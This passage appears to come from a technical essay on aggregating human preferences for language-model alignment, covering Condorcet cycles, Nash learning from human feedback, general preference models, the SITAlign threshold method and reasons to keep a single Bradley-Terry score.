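The single score would be less of a problem if a company could find the groups within its pool of raters and fit a score to each. The proof that Raheja and Pochhi report rules this out if the company has only pairwise comparisons. Two pools of raters show why:

- In the first pool, half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
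- In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

In both pools, each answer wins exactly half of its comparisons with every other answer. If each rater anonymously compares only one pair, the two datasets look the same however large they are, and a Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers equal scores. But if the company wants an answer that nobody ranks last, it should choose B for the first pool and A for the second.

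Asking each rater to rank all three answers would reveal the difference. So would asking her to compare all three pairs, provided the company links her marks. The information is missing because the company has separated the comparisons, so collecting more isolated ones would not restore it.

### Choosing answers without a single score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to a request and predicts how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Because the preference model does not have to give each answer a score, it can represent cyclic preferences.

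The difficulty is then to say which answer is best. Nash learning looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities with which the language model writes each possible answer. Its objective is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P is how often people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. The solution wins at least half the time against every rival. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to write the answer that people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

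With the even cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. Every rival policy wins against this mix exactly half the time. No single answer is best, because for each one, two thirds of people prefer another.

The Nash solution changes gradually as the mix of raters changes. Suppose 35% of raters hold the first ranking (A, B, C), 35% the second (B, C, A) and 30% the third (C, A, B). A language model that follows the Nash solution writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, while a Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. If the shares of raters become 30%, 35% and 35%, the Nash probabilities for A, B and C become 30%, 40% and 30%. The highest Bradley-Terry score moves from B to C, so a language model that fully maximised the score would switch from always writing B to always writing C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution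 better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

That argument applies only when there is a cycle at the top. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash solution is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other by majority. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, Nash learning always produces A, and nothing reflects the preferences of the other 49%. Nash learning would also leave out the college grant, because it counts how many people prefer an answer and not how strongly they prefer it. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, an answer that beats all the others becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so with 100 times as many answers it is about a tenth as large.

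Even when Nash learning produces a mixture, it doesn't match answers to people. Someone who ranks the answers A, B, C may get C, whereas a model given her group as input could give her A.

In practice, both RLHF and Nash learning penalize moving too far from the original language model. This penalty keeps some variety in either method's answers, and as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, it gives the Nash game exactly one solution. Liu and colleagues contrast the two methods as the penalty approaches zero.

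Munos and colleagues tried 12 versions of their method on a summarising task, with another AI model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. It preferred the best version to ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, but only five of the 12 won more than half their comparisons with RLHF, and one won just 15%. The researchers say that they wanted to show how to implement the method and not that it was superior. Without human judges, the result does not show that people would prefer the summaries. Nor does it show that cycles in the preference data had anything to do with the improvement. (PaLM 2's verdicts on the systems do contain a small cycle. It preferred RLHF to one version of Nash learning, that version to another, and the other to RLHF, but two of the three win rates were 50.1%.)

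### How a model can represent a cycle

A preference model that takes in two answers at once can be slow because it has to process every pair separately. General preference models process each answer once to give it a vector (a list of numbers), then combine two vectors into a score for the pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that these models can represent cycles because the score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the answers reverses its sign.

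In the simplest version, answer x has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the score for x against y is

s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

This score gives the log-odds that people prefer x to y. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the score reduces to x₁ − y₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if we use the two numbers as coordinates and place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, each answer can beat the next by the same amount. A radius of about 0.89 gives log-odds of ln 2 for each pair, which fits the two-in-three cycle exactly.

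*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested general preference models on four datasets constructed to contain cycles. In one dataset, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful answers beat helpful ones, and helpful answers beat honest ones. The general preference models predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry models. A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it must get at least one comparison wrong in every cycle of three. This limits its accuracy to about 67% if the three comparisons are equally common. The test shows that general preference models can learn cycles, but it did not measure how often raters' judgements contain them.

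### Thresholds for some criteria

Another way to avoid a single overall score is to score each criterion separately. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) cites Simon's work on satisficing and presents a method called SITAlign, which maximises one criterion, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. It does this without retraining the language model. Before the model writes each token, SITAlign considers 10 candidates, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be after each one, and adjusts their probabilities.

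The calculation gives each secondary criterion a weight, which is zero if the answer is likely to pass the threshold anyway and otherwise rises to make it pass. Older methods combine the criteria with fixed weights, so they keep rewarding extra harmlessness when an answer is already harmless.

This differs from satisficing as Simon described it, because SITAlign does not stop at the first acceptable answer. It also does not abandon utility functions altogether. SITAlign applies its threshold to an average score. With a threshold of −12, an equal mixture of answers with harmlessness scores of −4 and −20 could pass, although half of them score well below the threshold. If the threshold applied to each finished answer instead, a single utility function could represent the choice by ranking every answer that passes above every answer that fails, and ranking those that pass by helpfulness.

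Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with a leading method that uses fixed weights, and GPT-4 judged the answers. On requests from a safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was higher by a margin of 22.3%. In another test, where the threshold applied to humour, helpfulness improved by about 10%. But the fixed-weight method did better on the criteria that had thresholds. Raising SITAlign's threshold also improved harmlessness and reduced helpfulness, so the two methods may differ only in how they balance the criteria. The comparison favours SITAlign only if extra harmlessness above the threshold has little value.

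*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* offers one experiment in support of that premise. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers with harmlessness scores of −12 or higher to be harmless. This result helps in choosing a threshold, but the experiment included no human raters, and a yes-or-no question cannot show whether people care about differences between answers that pass. SITAlign assumes, without testing, that people satisfice. In the laboratory, Caplin and colleagues found that people's thresholds rose with the number of options, so even people who satisfice might not have the fixed threshold that SITAlign needs.

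### Reasons to keep a single score

A single score can be a good summary even when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by average utility if each rater's departures from that average are independent across answers and equally variable for every answer. These conditions are plausible when raters want the same thing and misjudge answers at random, but not for the college grant, where raters disagree much more about one answer than about the others.

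Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and others in favour of RLHF. If only one person judges each pair of answers, RLHF ranks an answer first whenever it has won all its comparisons. This removes the conflict between the Borda count and the majority, but only because a single vote now counts as the majority for each pair. In the example where 60% of raters prefer A to B, that vote goes to B 40% of the time.

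Scores also take less work to use than comparisons. Choosing the best of 100 answers takes 100 scores, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only 99, but if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner may depend on which answers are compared first. With the three raters, C wins if A and B are compared first, and A wins if B and C are.

Representing cycles may improve predictions only slightly. In the even cycle, a model with the correct win rate for every pair predicts 67% of raters' choices correctly. A single score that ranks the answers A, B, C orders two of the three pairs correctly and predicts 56% of choices. That difference matters if most comparisons belong to strong cycles, but it would affect few predictions in a mostly transitive dataset. A more flexible model can also fit chance patterns as if they were cycles when there are few judgements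 of each pair. To show that it needs such a model, a company would have to show that the model predicts new human choices better than a well-fitted single score does, especially on trios of answers where the same people have compared all three pairs.

Dropping the single score would not correct errors that raters share. If hurried raters always choose the longer piece of tax advice, their judgements contain no cycle, and a preference model learns that the longer answer wins. The longest answer then beats every other answer by majority, so Nash learning selects it too.
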